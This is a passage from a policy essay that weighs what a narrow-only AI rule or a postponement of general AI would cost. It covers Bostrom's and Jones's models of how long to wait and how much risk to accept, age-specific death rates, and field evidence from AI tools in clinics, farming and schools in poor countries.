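Narrow tools increasingly depend on general ones, so counting AlphaFold or a hurricane model as "kept" is becoming less safe. General agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, including Google DeepMind, which built both. A ban on those agents would therefore slow the next version of AlphaFold. The line between narrow and general AI is also blurred in drug discovery. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* describes the platform that found rentosertib's target as based partly on pretrained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, and trained partly on scientific reports and trial results. Some narrow products, like the clinical checker, contain a general model.

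Aguirre's plan has the same weakness. *Keep the Future Human* proposes using AI to help prove mathematically that software is safe, and to rewrite existing programs to be verifiably secure. General agents do much of this kind of work today, so a strict rule could hold back the tools meant to make the permitted systems trustworthy.

The objection is a good one, but it is mainly about speed. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 made its breakthrough, Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, and Nimbus identified zasocitinib. ChatGPT was not released until late 2022. The hurricane model learned from weather data and storm records, and people still interpret its output. Lowry points out that computer models' forecasts can swing back and forth every 6 or 12 hours, and that the National Hurricane Center gives up some accuracy to keep its own forecasts steady enough for planning evacuations. Dan Brown,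 who runs the center's operations division, told AFP that the specialist "becomes more important than ever".

In an invented example, a new screening tool needs two years of data collection, followed by two years of programming and analysis. If general agents do the second part four times as fast, the tool takes two and a half years instead of four, so withdrawing them would delay it by 18 months. A freeze would delay the tool by at most the remaining six months of programming and analysis, unless stronger AI could also have collected the data faster, for instance by running laboratories. In that case the delay could be much longer.

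The table therefore separates the benefits people already have from those still to come. If a postponement set its threshold below today's best agents, the third column would apply to work that needs those agents, even if weaker assistants stayed legal.

| Benefit | If today's assistants and agents stay | If the law withdraws them | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Kept; later versions slightly delayed | Kept; later versions delayed | Biologists, then some patients |
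| Hurricane forecasts | Kept; later versions slightly delayed | Kept; later versions delayed | People in the path of storms |
| Driverless taxis | Kept | Kept; improvements perhaps delayed | Road users in five US urban areas |
| Drugs from specialist AI | Kept, if trials succeed | Kept, if trials succeed; new candidates delayed | Patients with the diseases that companies choose, some of them first in China |
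| Mathematical results | Existing proofs kept; harder ones delayed | Existing proofs kept; new ones delayed, perhaps by years | Mathematicians, and much later others |
| Everyday advice across many subjects | Kept at today's quality; improvements delayed | Lost | Users, above all those without a doctor or lawyer to ask |
| Software written by agents | Kept at today's speed | Existing programs kept; new ones delayed and dearer | Software firms and their customers |
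| Treatments that only stronger general AI could find | Delayed by a postponement; lost under a permanent ban | Delayed or lost in the same way | People alive when trials end, many of them not yet ill |

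## Estimating what delay costs the sick and the old

Treatments that only stronger general AI could find are the hardest of these losses to measure, because nobody knows what the treatments would be. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom avoids the question of which diseases would be cured first by supposing that a successful launch would stop ageing altogether. He then asks how much risk people now alive should accept to get there and how long they should wait for a safer attempt. His answers are averages over everybody, but the method also works for a single age group.

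### A risky operation

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small risk of death each day that adds up over time. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. He could also wait in the hope of finding a more skilful surgeon, but he might die in the meantime.

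The comparison with surgery is fair in that doing nothing is also dangerous, since 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. It is weaker on consent, because a surgeon operates only on a patient who has agreed, while an AI launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had not agreed to it.

Bostrom's now-or-never rule sets the limit on acceptable risk at one minus the ratio of the years a person can expect to live without superintelligence to the years they can expect with it. If those figures are 40 and 1,400 years, the limit is 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved hard to treat, the second figure would be 60 and the limit would fall to 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

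Old and young also disagree much more when the possible gain in lifespan is small, at least when the choice is between now and never. An American aged 80 has about nine years left on average, and one aged 30 has about fifty. With 1,400 years of life on offer, the rule gives them similar limits, 99% for the older person and 96% for the younger. With a modest medical benefit of 20 extra years each, the limits are 69% and 29%.

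### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, waiting makes the launch safer. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that the risk is 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Meanwhile people go on dying, at an assumed 2.5% a year. Each year of research removes less risk than the year before, because a tenth of a smaller number is smaller, but the death rate stays the same. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

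(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate of safety progress (0.105 here, the continuous equivalent of 10% a year). The result is just under 19%, which the risk reaches after 9.4 years. At that point another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk. But about 2% of people would die during that year who would otherwise have lived through a successful launch, so the extra year gains nothing.

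Bostrom then adds three complications, and each row of the table also includes the complications from the rows above it. In every case, the risk falls by a tenth each year.

| Assumption | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
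| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year adds less than the last | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting has a larger effect than the second row suggests. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life count for about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years count for about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the current one, rather than 35 times as much. Under the now-or-never rule, the acceptable risk would drop from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure therefore holds only if people today value a year of life in the thirty-fifth century as much as next year.

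The assumption that each additional year of life is worth less than the one before reflects how people seem to feel about gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics that, before discounting, values 1,400 years at about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. Using this curve lengthens the waits a little.

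Even with all three complications, somebody who starts from a 50% risk that launching will kill everyone should launch when that risk falls to 20.6%. Readers who find this monstrous are probably giving weight to something Bostrom deliberately leaves out, such as people who have not been born. He takes a person-affecting view throughout, and he says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

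The speed of safety research matters as much as the starting risk, though in an odd way. In the basic model with a 50% risk, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but only 3.9 years if it falls by half, because the work is soon done. If it falls by just 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, since people would die waiting for very little. Long waits make sense when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily. (One published entry is wrong here. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.)

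The timing of the delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after general AI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, general AI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another twelve, then more slowly. If the risk is 50% today, the best plan is to build the system and pause for 1.3 years before releasing it, which is as long as the fast progress lasts.

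This is awkward for a narrow-only policy because it would forbid anyone to build the system, so all the waiting would happen in the years when it achieves least. Supporters can answer that a system too dangerous to release may also be too dangerous to build and test, in which case there is no safe period of fast progress. Bostrom's numbers for that period are guesses, so they can't resolve the disagreement.

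Postponing for a fixed number of years also has the drawback of ignoring what researchers learn in the meantime. Bostrom also models a version in which nobody knows the starting risk, but safety tests provide some evidence about it. In the scenario just described, the average pause grows from 1.3 years to 3.2, and the average risk at launch falls from 20.2% to 17.3%. Developers launch early when the tests go well and wait longer when they go badly. A law could copy this by tying the end of the postponement to test results instead of a date.

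### The chance of dying during the wait

The chance of dying within a year depends heavily on age, so a single rate of 2.5% is inaccurate for almost everyone. For an American, the chance is roughly 0.15% at age 30, 1% at 60 and 5% at 80. Each year it rises by about 4% of its previous value in the thirties, 7% in the sixties and 11% in the eighties. For exact calculations, the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* gives the chance by sex and year of age, based on 2023 death rates.

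The chance of surviving a longer delay is the product of the chances of surviving each year. The 80-year-old has a 95% chance of surviving the first year, then 94.5%, 93.8%, 93.2% and 92.4% in the next four. That gives a 72% chance of surviving all five years and a 28% chance of dying during them.

The next table adds two patients. One has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the lung disease that rentosertib may treat, and is in a group where half die within three years. The other is the heart patient, with an assumed life expectancy of six months. Both rows use a constant death rate. The last column applies Bostrom's basic timing model to each person's death rate, again with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year.

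| Person | Dies within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Wait that suits them best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 0.15% | 0.8% | 1.8% | About 24 years |
| Aged 60 | 1% | 6% | 13% | About 11 years |
| Aged 80 | 5% | 28% | 58% | About 2½ years |
| Lung patient | 21% | 69% | 90% | None |
| Heart patient | 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% | None |

The generations now disagree widely about when to launch general AI. The 30-year-old would wait until the risk had fallen to about 4%, the 60-year-old to 16% and the 80-year-old to 38%. The lung patient would accept 68%, and so would launch immediately at the starting risk of 50%. A ten-year postponement would suit the 60-year-old fairly well but would be too short for the 30-year-old. It would be a disaster for the others if general AI could save them on the day it launched.

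Bostrom's constant yearly death rate of 2.5% is also too high for the near future, since the world's 62 million yearly deaths are about 0.75% of its population. Using 0.75% in the same formula lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to about 20. The true best wait is somewhat shorter than that, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still much longer than the waits in his tables. His general finding that waits should usually be short depends a good deal on this simplification.

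The Social Security life table combines the death rates of people of every age in a single year, so it assumes that an 80-year-old in 2033 will face the same risks as an 80-year-old in 2023. The alternative, following everyone born in a given year until the last of them has died, is usually not feasible (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026, *United States Life Tables, 2024*). For delays of ten years or less, the two methods give similar results.

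People do not always want what would best serve their own survival. Haggstrom, who is 58, finds the case for speeding up AI abhorrent and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65. An average American of 58 has roughly a 7% chance of dying before 65 from ordinary causes, so a person that age would consider AI the bigger threat only if they put its risk over those seven years above 7%. Many old people would also accept a longer wait for the sake of their grandchildren. Bostrom replies that the young care about their parents and grandparents too, and that the two effects may roughly cancel out.

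### Deaths per year of delay

Most readers will not believe in 1,400-year lives, and an estimate of the losses doesn't need them. A simpler calculation starts from the 62 million people who die each year and multiplies by three fractions:

1. the share of those deaths that general AI would prevent;
2. the share of the preventable deaths that narrow systems would fail to prevent;
3. the share of the remaining patients whom the treatments would actually reach.

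Suppose general AI could prevent 20% of deaths, or 12.4 million a year, and narrow systems would not prevent half of these, or 6.2 million. If treatments reached 30% of those patients, each year of delay would result in about 1.9 million deaths.

Nobody has measured any of the three fractions. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Fraction | Low value | Deaths per year of delay | High value | Deaths per year of delay |
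|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI would prevent | 5% | 0.5 million | 60% | 5.6 million |
| Narrow systems would miss | 20% | 0.7 million | 80% | 3.0 million |
| Treatments would reach | 10% | 0.6 million | 80% | 5.0 million |
| All three together | All low | 62,000 | All high | 24 million |

The top of the range is almost 400 times the bottom, so the 1.9 million is only an example. Because the fractions multiply, doubling any of them doubles the answer. The first fraction is the most uncertain, and more data about today's AI will not narrow it much, since it concerns systems that do not exist yet. The second is easier to study, because researchers could ask specialists what is holding up progress on each of the main causes of death.

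The third fraction should be the share of patients whom a treatment would eventually reach, unless narrow systems catch up in the meantime. Using the share reached in the first year, which is usually small, would understate the loss because a delay also sets back every later stage of the treatment's spread. Suppose a treatment reaches 4% of patients in its first year, 8% in its second and so on up to 80% in its twentieth. If it arrives a year late, it misses an additional 4% of patients in each of those twenty years, which adds up to 80% of one year's patients. Using 80% instead of 30% raises the estimate to 5 million deaths per year of delay, most of them long after the delay is over.

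Counting deaths also gives equal weight to a child and a 95-year-old. Life-years are a better unit because deaths can only be postponed, and life-years measure by how long. If each of the 1.9 million people would have gained ten years, a year of delay means a loss of about 19 million life-years, or roughly 20 hours for each person alive. In Bostrom's basic model, the average person loses 34 years if a perfectly safe launch is delayed by a year. That is about 15,000 times as much, nearly all because he assumes everyone would get near-permanent youth.

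### Why longer lives justify more risk than higher incomes

Economists usually describe AI's benefits as growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much risk of human extinction faster growth would justify, and found that it depends on how quickly extra consumption adds less to people's satisfaction as they get richer. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, people should run the AI for 40 years. They would face a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period, and would be 55 times richer if they survived.

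Economists often assume that people are more cautious than that, and that their satisfaction approaches a limit however rich they become. Under this assumption, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

Jones then considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or brings permanently faster growth. A cautious person would accept up to a 4.9% risk that everyone dies, and a more cautious person up to 1.9%. Infinite consumption would raise those limits to only 7.1% and 2.6%. But if AI brought the same faster growth and also halved the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the limits would rise to 29% and 26.5%.

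The reason is that longer life and extinction are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". Extra spending adds little to a rich person's life, but an extra year of life is worth about as much as any other year. In his model, future years lose 1% of their value annually through discounting and another 1% because people may not live to see them. At 2% a year in total, a lifetime is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 good years. If the death rate halves, the total falls to 1.5% and a lifetime is worth about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as a certain 50, so a person should accept a 25% risk of extinction for the longer life alone. Faster growth accounts for the rest of the risk worth accepting.

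The effect is smaller with real death rates. Jones assumes that the rate is the same at every age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. But the risk of death roughly doubles with every eight years of later adult life. Halving it would make an 80-year-old about as safe as a 72-year-old is now, which would raise life expectancy but not double it. An average person with 40 years left might gain eight, which would make a now-or-never gamble worth a risk of up to 17% before discounting. An 80-year-old's remaining life would rise from about nine years to fourteen, which would justify a risk of 36%. For a 30-year-old, the figure is about 14%. These limits are still several times higher than those that growth alone would justify for a cautious person, so the main finding still holds.

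In Jones's model with infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the risk a cautious person would accept only if AI leaves death rates unchanged. In that case, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too and there would be more of them.

Jones's limits, like the 97% figure, apply only to a permanent ban. He notes that it may be best to wait while safety research is still lowering the risk.

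### Whether the medicine would come in time

All of Bostrom's models assume that people stop ageing on the day of a successful launch. Yet he doubts that AI slightly short of general intelligence would cut death rates quickly in the years just before then, because treatments need clinical trials and take time to spread. A superintelligence could hardly avoid either delay, so his assumption is hard to reconcile with his doubts.

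Suppose again that general AI arrives in year 4 under ordinary safety rules and in year 10 under a narrow-only policy, and that the cure comes either immediately or seven years later. The next table gives each person's chance of dying in the six years between when the cure would arrive under ordinary rules and when it would arrive under the narrow-only policy.

| Person today | Cure on the day of launch (year 4 or year 10) | Cure seven years later (year 11 or year 17) |
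|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Aged 60 | 9% | 12% |
| Aged 80 | 37% | 27% |
| Aged 90 | 42% | 4% |
| Lung patient | 30% | 6% |
| Heart patient | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

If the cure came at once, the very old would lose most, and the lung patient would also have a lot at stake. With a seven-year lag, nearly all the 90-year-olds and lung patients die before the cure in either case, and people now in their middle or late seventies lose most. The heart patient, on whom the whole argument is modeled, loses nothing in either column. A patient with months to live has a strong interest in general AI only if it is months away and cures follow immediately.

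The figures are upper limits because they assume that the cure works for everyone and reaches everyone. If the treatment helped only a third of 80-year-olds, their loss with the lag would be 9% instead of 27%. The loss also depends on which kind of treatment comes first. A drug that slows ageing may help a 50-year-old a great deal but do little for someone whose heart and kidneys are already failing, whereas rejuvenation would help the oldest most. Bostrom assumes rejuvenation, which is probably harder to achieve.

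Medicine will also improve without general AI, though perhaps not by much. The central assumption in the Social Security Administration's *2026 Long Range Demographic Assumptions* (2026) is that US death rates will fall by 0.73% a year in the long run. At that pace they would be 7% lower after ten years, and halving them, as AI does in Jones's example, would take about 95 years. Under the most optimistic assumption about longevity, a fall of 1.24% a year, halving would take 56 years. Ordinary progress would therefore barely change the earlier table of deaths during a delay, lowering an 80-year-old's ten-year risk of death by only a percentage point or two.

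Narrow AI could change the estimate much more if it sped up medicine. If narrow systems failed to prevent half of the preventable deaths in the first year of a postponement, 45% in the second, and five points less in each later year, a ten-year delay would lead to about 10 million deaths instead of the 19 million given by multiplying 1.9 million by ten. The gap between narrow and general AI could also widen if general AI under ordinary rules kept finding treatments faster than specialised tools could.

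Progress of this kind would make waiting less harmful and more attractive. Bostrom reruns his models assuming that death rates fall to those of a healthy 20-year-old before anyone releases general AI. In the scenario where general AI is five years away and a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. He adds that a longer wait makes sense as soon as people know they will live longer, even if the treatments haven't arrived yet. If it became clear that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would expose people to less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. His main results leave out such a breakthrough, and he doesn't estimate how likely one is without general AI, though that probability may matter more than anything else in the calculation for somebody aged 60.

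## Comparing narrow tools and general assistants in poor countries

In poor countries, many people die of illnesses that doctors already know how to treat, because they never saw a doctor or because whoever saw them made a mistake. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 paper by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues on a trial in Kenya. Good advice from a machine could save lives in poor countries without any new medical discovery. These countries might therefore lose the most from a narrow-only policy, unless narrow tools can give much the same help.

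### Small AI is not always narrow AI

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* is the fullest account of AI in developing countries. Its main claim is that AI could let these countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The Bank means spreading existing expertise, whereas Amodei's forecast of a compressed century was about new discoveries. Training enough doctors, farm advisers and skilled officials can take generations, but software could make some of their knowledge available much sooner.

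The Bank does not think this requires the most powerful systems. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said at the report's launch that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" (World Bank, 2026). The Bank attributes the gains already visible in public services largely to predictive algorithms, which estimate a number or pick a category and do not converse. Kenya's courts use one to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, which has helped reduce a large backlog. The Bank also classified 1,640 government contracts for back-office AI in low- and lower-middle-income countries and found that most were for predictive systems. Contracts are an incomplete record, though, because they don't cover officials' use of free chatbots for tasks such as drafting letters.

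All this seems to suit a narrow-only policy, as does the Bank's enthusiasm for "small AI", although the Bank's term also covers some very large models. In the technology industry, a small model is one with few parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The Bank uses the term more loosely, for AI that works where electricity, bandwidth and good devices are scarce. That includes models that run offline on a phone, tools built for one task, and very large models in distant data centres that people can reach by text message or voice call.

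Ask Viamo Anything is an example of this last kind. People in Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia dial a local number on a basic phone, ask a question aloud and hear an answer about health, farming, school or work. The Bank counts this as small AI, but a legislature would see it as a general assistant. Even the models that are small are usually adapted from larger ones. A government could therefore accept all of the Bank's advice and still pass a rule banning some of the tools the Bank recommends.

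### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

The monsoon forecasts of 2025 are the best evidence that a narrow system can help very large numbers of poor people. A farmer who sows at the first rain may lose the crop if the rain then stops, and one who waits too long loses part of the season. Farmers therefore need to know when continuous rain will reach their farms, but most public forecasts gave only the date when the monsoon would reach Kerala, at the southern tip of India.

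In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested how well six AI weather models and one conventional model forecast the local start of the monsoon. They defined the start as the first five-day spell of rain typical of the place's wet season, and compared each model with a simple baseline, the average start date in past years. Most of the models had been trained on weather records beginning in 1979, so only six recent seasons could be used as fair tests. The researchers added more by running the models on the seasons from 1965 to 1978, before those records began.

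Up to 15 days ahead, most models' dates for central India were about two days more accurate than the historical average. A few remained useful for about three weeks. No model was best on every measure, so the team combined two, one from Google and one from the European weather centre, with over a century of Indian rainfall records.

Two days is a modest improvement, but the forecasts were most useful in 2025, an unusual year. The rains reached southern India early, moved north for about a week and then stalled for almost three weeks. Both models predicted the stall in forecasts started on 20 May. India's agriculture ministry texted the combined forecast to 38 million farmers, giving odds rather than a single date, and the state of Odisha reached nearly a million more by voice message.

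The most important figure is how many of the 38 million farmers planted differently. It was still unknown when the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which led the testing, described the programme, because its researchers had not yet surveyed the farmers. Even if only one in twenty acted on the message, that would be 1.9 million farms. The economist Michael Kremer, a director at the institute, estimates that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. His estimate must rest on earlier evidence, such as an experiment in about 250 villages where farmers with a month's warning changed their plans. In the state of Telangana, according to the World Bank, AI forecasts led some farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560.

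These models only forecast weather, and anyone can run them on a desktop computer. People would keep them under any version of the rule. They may matter more in poor countries than in rich ones. Masiwal and colleagues point out that some poor countries' forecasts for tomorrow have been worse than rich countries' forecasts for next week.

### Screening for tuberculosis

Software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis is another narrow tool with an obvious use, because somebody has to interpret every X-ray and the shortage of radiologists is worst in poorer countries. The World Bank brief *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) describes handheld tuberculosis screening that works without constant broadband. Wadhwani AI, working with India's tuberculosis authorities, developed a still simpler tool that analyzes the sound of a person's cough and correctly flagged nine in ten people.

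A screening tool of either kind is used to choose who should have a laboratory test, not to make a diagnosis. Suppose 50 people in a district of 10,000 have tuberculosis, and a tool catches 45 of them but also flags a tenth of the healthy. Along with the 45 patients, 995 healthy people will be sent for tests. That is about 22 false alarms for every case found, but the laboratory does 1,040 tests instead of 10,000. A general assistant would add little here, because the task is always the same and the next step is always a test.

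Narrow tools still depend on conditions in the clinic. Google Health's system for detecting a diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20% of the pictures nurses took, because the lighting in the clinics did not match that in its training images. Uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took over a minute, and one clinic lost its internet connection for two hours in a day. In Bangladesh, however, AI imaging raised the number of patients screened for the same disease each day by nearly 40%.

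### Two kinds of help in the same clinics

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried both a narrow tool and a general model. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training instead of a full medical degree. In 2019 and 2020 Penda added decision trees, which did not use AI, to its electronic records to remind staff of the guidelines for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda was making other improvements at the same time. The decision trees did very well on the conditions they covered, but patients came in with many other problems, and staff still took poor histories and missed diagnoses.

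Penda's next tool, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI that is now several generations old. It reads the notes as the clinical officer types them and shows a green, yellow or red light. Red means a possibly dangerous mistake, and the officer has to read the warning before going on. Penda built the tool by giving a general model instructions, local guidelines and examples, then locking it to this use, so whether a limit to narrow systems would allow it depends on how a regulator classifies it.

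Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians who did or didn't have the tool. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, which implies that clinicians without it made a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits. When Penda telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

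Several of the study's authors work for OpenAI or Penda, which is one reason for caution. A more important reason is that the doctors judged care from written notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write better notes. Some of the drop in errors may therefore reflect better notes rather than better care.

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a stricter test that mainly measured patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

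Those figures make the tool look slightly harmful, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it (odds ratio 0.77). The plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The two results can point in opposite directions if the AI group happened to have more patients at clinics where treatment often fails. Here is an invented example with two clinics.

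| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because three quarters of its patients were at the clinic with sicker people. Adjusting for clinic means comparing patients within each clinic and then combining those comparisons.

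Something similar probably happened at Penda. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2% of the AI group's patients and 13% of the others. The researchers had assigned clinicians rather than patients to the two groups, and 103 clinicians are too few for chance to spread them evenly over 16 clinics. The paper does not give failure rates by clinic, so this remains an inference. Differences between individual clinicians, which the adjustment also covers, may have contributed.

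The adjusted figure, which is the better guide, corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. But the trial was only large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a difference in deaths or hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

### Better advice than the clinicians took

The trial's other findings show more of what would be lost under a ban. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and judged the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better when clinicians had the tool. The panel also checked 1,000 of the red warnings and rated 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's response was not justified in 72% of cases.

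Even at Penda, which had worked hard to win its staff over, staff did not use much of the good advice. A more powerful model would not by itself change that, which suggests these patients would lose rather little from a freeze on new models. Withdrawing all general models would take away whatever benefit the tool brings them.

The price is hardly an obstacle. The model cost $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15. If the tool prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs $8 in model fees, before counting software and staff. Unlike most clinics in poor countries, Penda has computerised records, regular audits and peer review, so its care was probably better than average to begin with. A weaker clinic with the same equipment might benefit more, but one that keeps its records on paper could not use the tool.

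Both studies compared a general model with ordinary care. To find out what people would lose under a narrow-only policy, researchers would have to compare the general model with a good specialist tool, perhaps an expanded version of the decision trees that had worked well.

### Tutors, teachers and shopkeepers

One promising narrow tool in education is Rori, a tutor in Ghana that teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. That is a large gain for some 35 hours of practice, but its size depends on how much pupils learn in an ordinary school year. In sub-Saharan Africa that may be very little, since 89% of ten-year-olds there cannot read a simple text. A tutor for one subject could probably run on a narrow system, or at least on a small model.

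The Bank describes several other tools, some of which would be harder to keep if AI were limited to narrow systems. The last column is a judgement about what each job requires.

| Tool | Finding | Does the job require a general model? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuru, which diagnoses crop disease offline from a leaf | It outperformed farm advisers | No |
| PROMPTS, a chatbot for mothers in Kenya | In a randomised trial in 40 facilities, mothers learned more and sought care more often | Perhaps not |
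| A WhatsApp assistant for teachers in Sierra Leone | Teachers increasingly preferred it to web searches, because it was cheaper and better at matching lessons to pupils | Probably |
| Ask Viamo Anything | After five to ten uses, callers went from one or two topics per conversation to between three and five | Yes |

Business advice has had more mixed results. In Kenya, owners of small businesses used an AI assistant on WhatsApp for help with stock, customers and advertising. Only businesses that were already doing well benefited, because their owners were better at choosing which advice to follow and putting it into practice.

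Penda had much the same difficulty. A general assistant produces many suggestions, and somebody has to recognise the good ones. Most of the successful narrow tools require less judgement, since a text message that rain is likely to stop next week, or a flag to test a particular person, is hard to misapply. If that pattern holds, people with the least expertise may get more from narrow tools than their need for broad advice would suggest.

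### What breadth is worth where specialists are scarce

One argument for general assistants is that people need help with many different problems. A country that needed advice on 40 subjects in 20 languages would need 800 narrow tools, and someone would have to build, test and update each one. Few companies would bother with the tools that only poor people want. A general assistant can cover most of these subjects and languages at once. Viamo's callers who came back asked about more subjects, which suggests that people value this range.

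Users in poor countries also have worse alternatives to a general assistant. In a rich country, a tenant with mould in her flat and a sick child could ring a doctor's surgery or a legal aid office. In a village with neither, she would have to rely on a neighbour's guess if she had no assistant.

General models also have weaknesses in poor countries. A clinical decision system trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. The largest models were trained mostly on text in a few languages, and local versions such as SEA-LION, for South-East Asia, sometimes do better in their own languages. If version (b) of the rule, the freeze, also forbids retraining, speakers of languages with little written text will be stuck with a poor assistant for as long as the law lasts, while English speakers keep an excellent one. An exemption for adapting existing models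 to new languages would remove much of that unfairness at little apparent risk.

Poor connectivity limits the benefits far more than price does. About 3.4 billion people do not have mobile internet, although 3.1 billion of them live where there is a signal. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of schools lack regular electricity and 68% lack consistent internet access. As of April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in the poorest countries.

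These obstacles make the loss smaller today, but they do not support a ban. A farmer who cannot get online loses nothing when a government withdraws chatbots, but she loses out later, when the network reaches her village and the assistant is no longer available. An estimate based on current use would therefore show the poorest countries losing least from withdrawal, even though they would probably lose most per user if the estimate were based on need.

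Reliance on foreign firms is the most serious objection. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, control the most advanced models, the chips and the data centres. The order of June 2026 showed how quickly users abroad can lose access through a decision they had no say in. The Bank recommends combining open models, which anyone can download and modify, with computing centres shared by neighbouring countries. Open models would also soften the effects of a narrow-only policy, since nobody can recall the copies clinics already have. But the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020, and a ban on training would stop new open models.

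### Who benefits inside a poor country

A country's average can hide the people who matter most to this comparison. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Fan and Nguyen (2026) measured which workers use AI. They took samples of about a million conversations with Claude, matched each conversation to an occupation and estimated how much time it saved. They then ranked each country's occupations by pay and compared the occupations' shares of the time saved with their shares of employment.

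The result is a number between −1 and +1. Zero means that each pay level's share of the saved time matches its share of workers, and a positive number means that better-paid occupations get more than their share. If the best-paid 5% of workers received all the saved time, the index would be 0.95.

| Country | Concentration index, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tanzania | 0.98 |
| India | 0.84 |
| Kenya | 0.78 |
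| United States | 0.49 |

(The American figure is slightly too high. The formula counts employment twice, and a calculation from the paper's own table of time savings gives 0.44. The correction is too small to account for the gap between rich and poor countries.)

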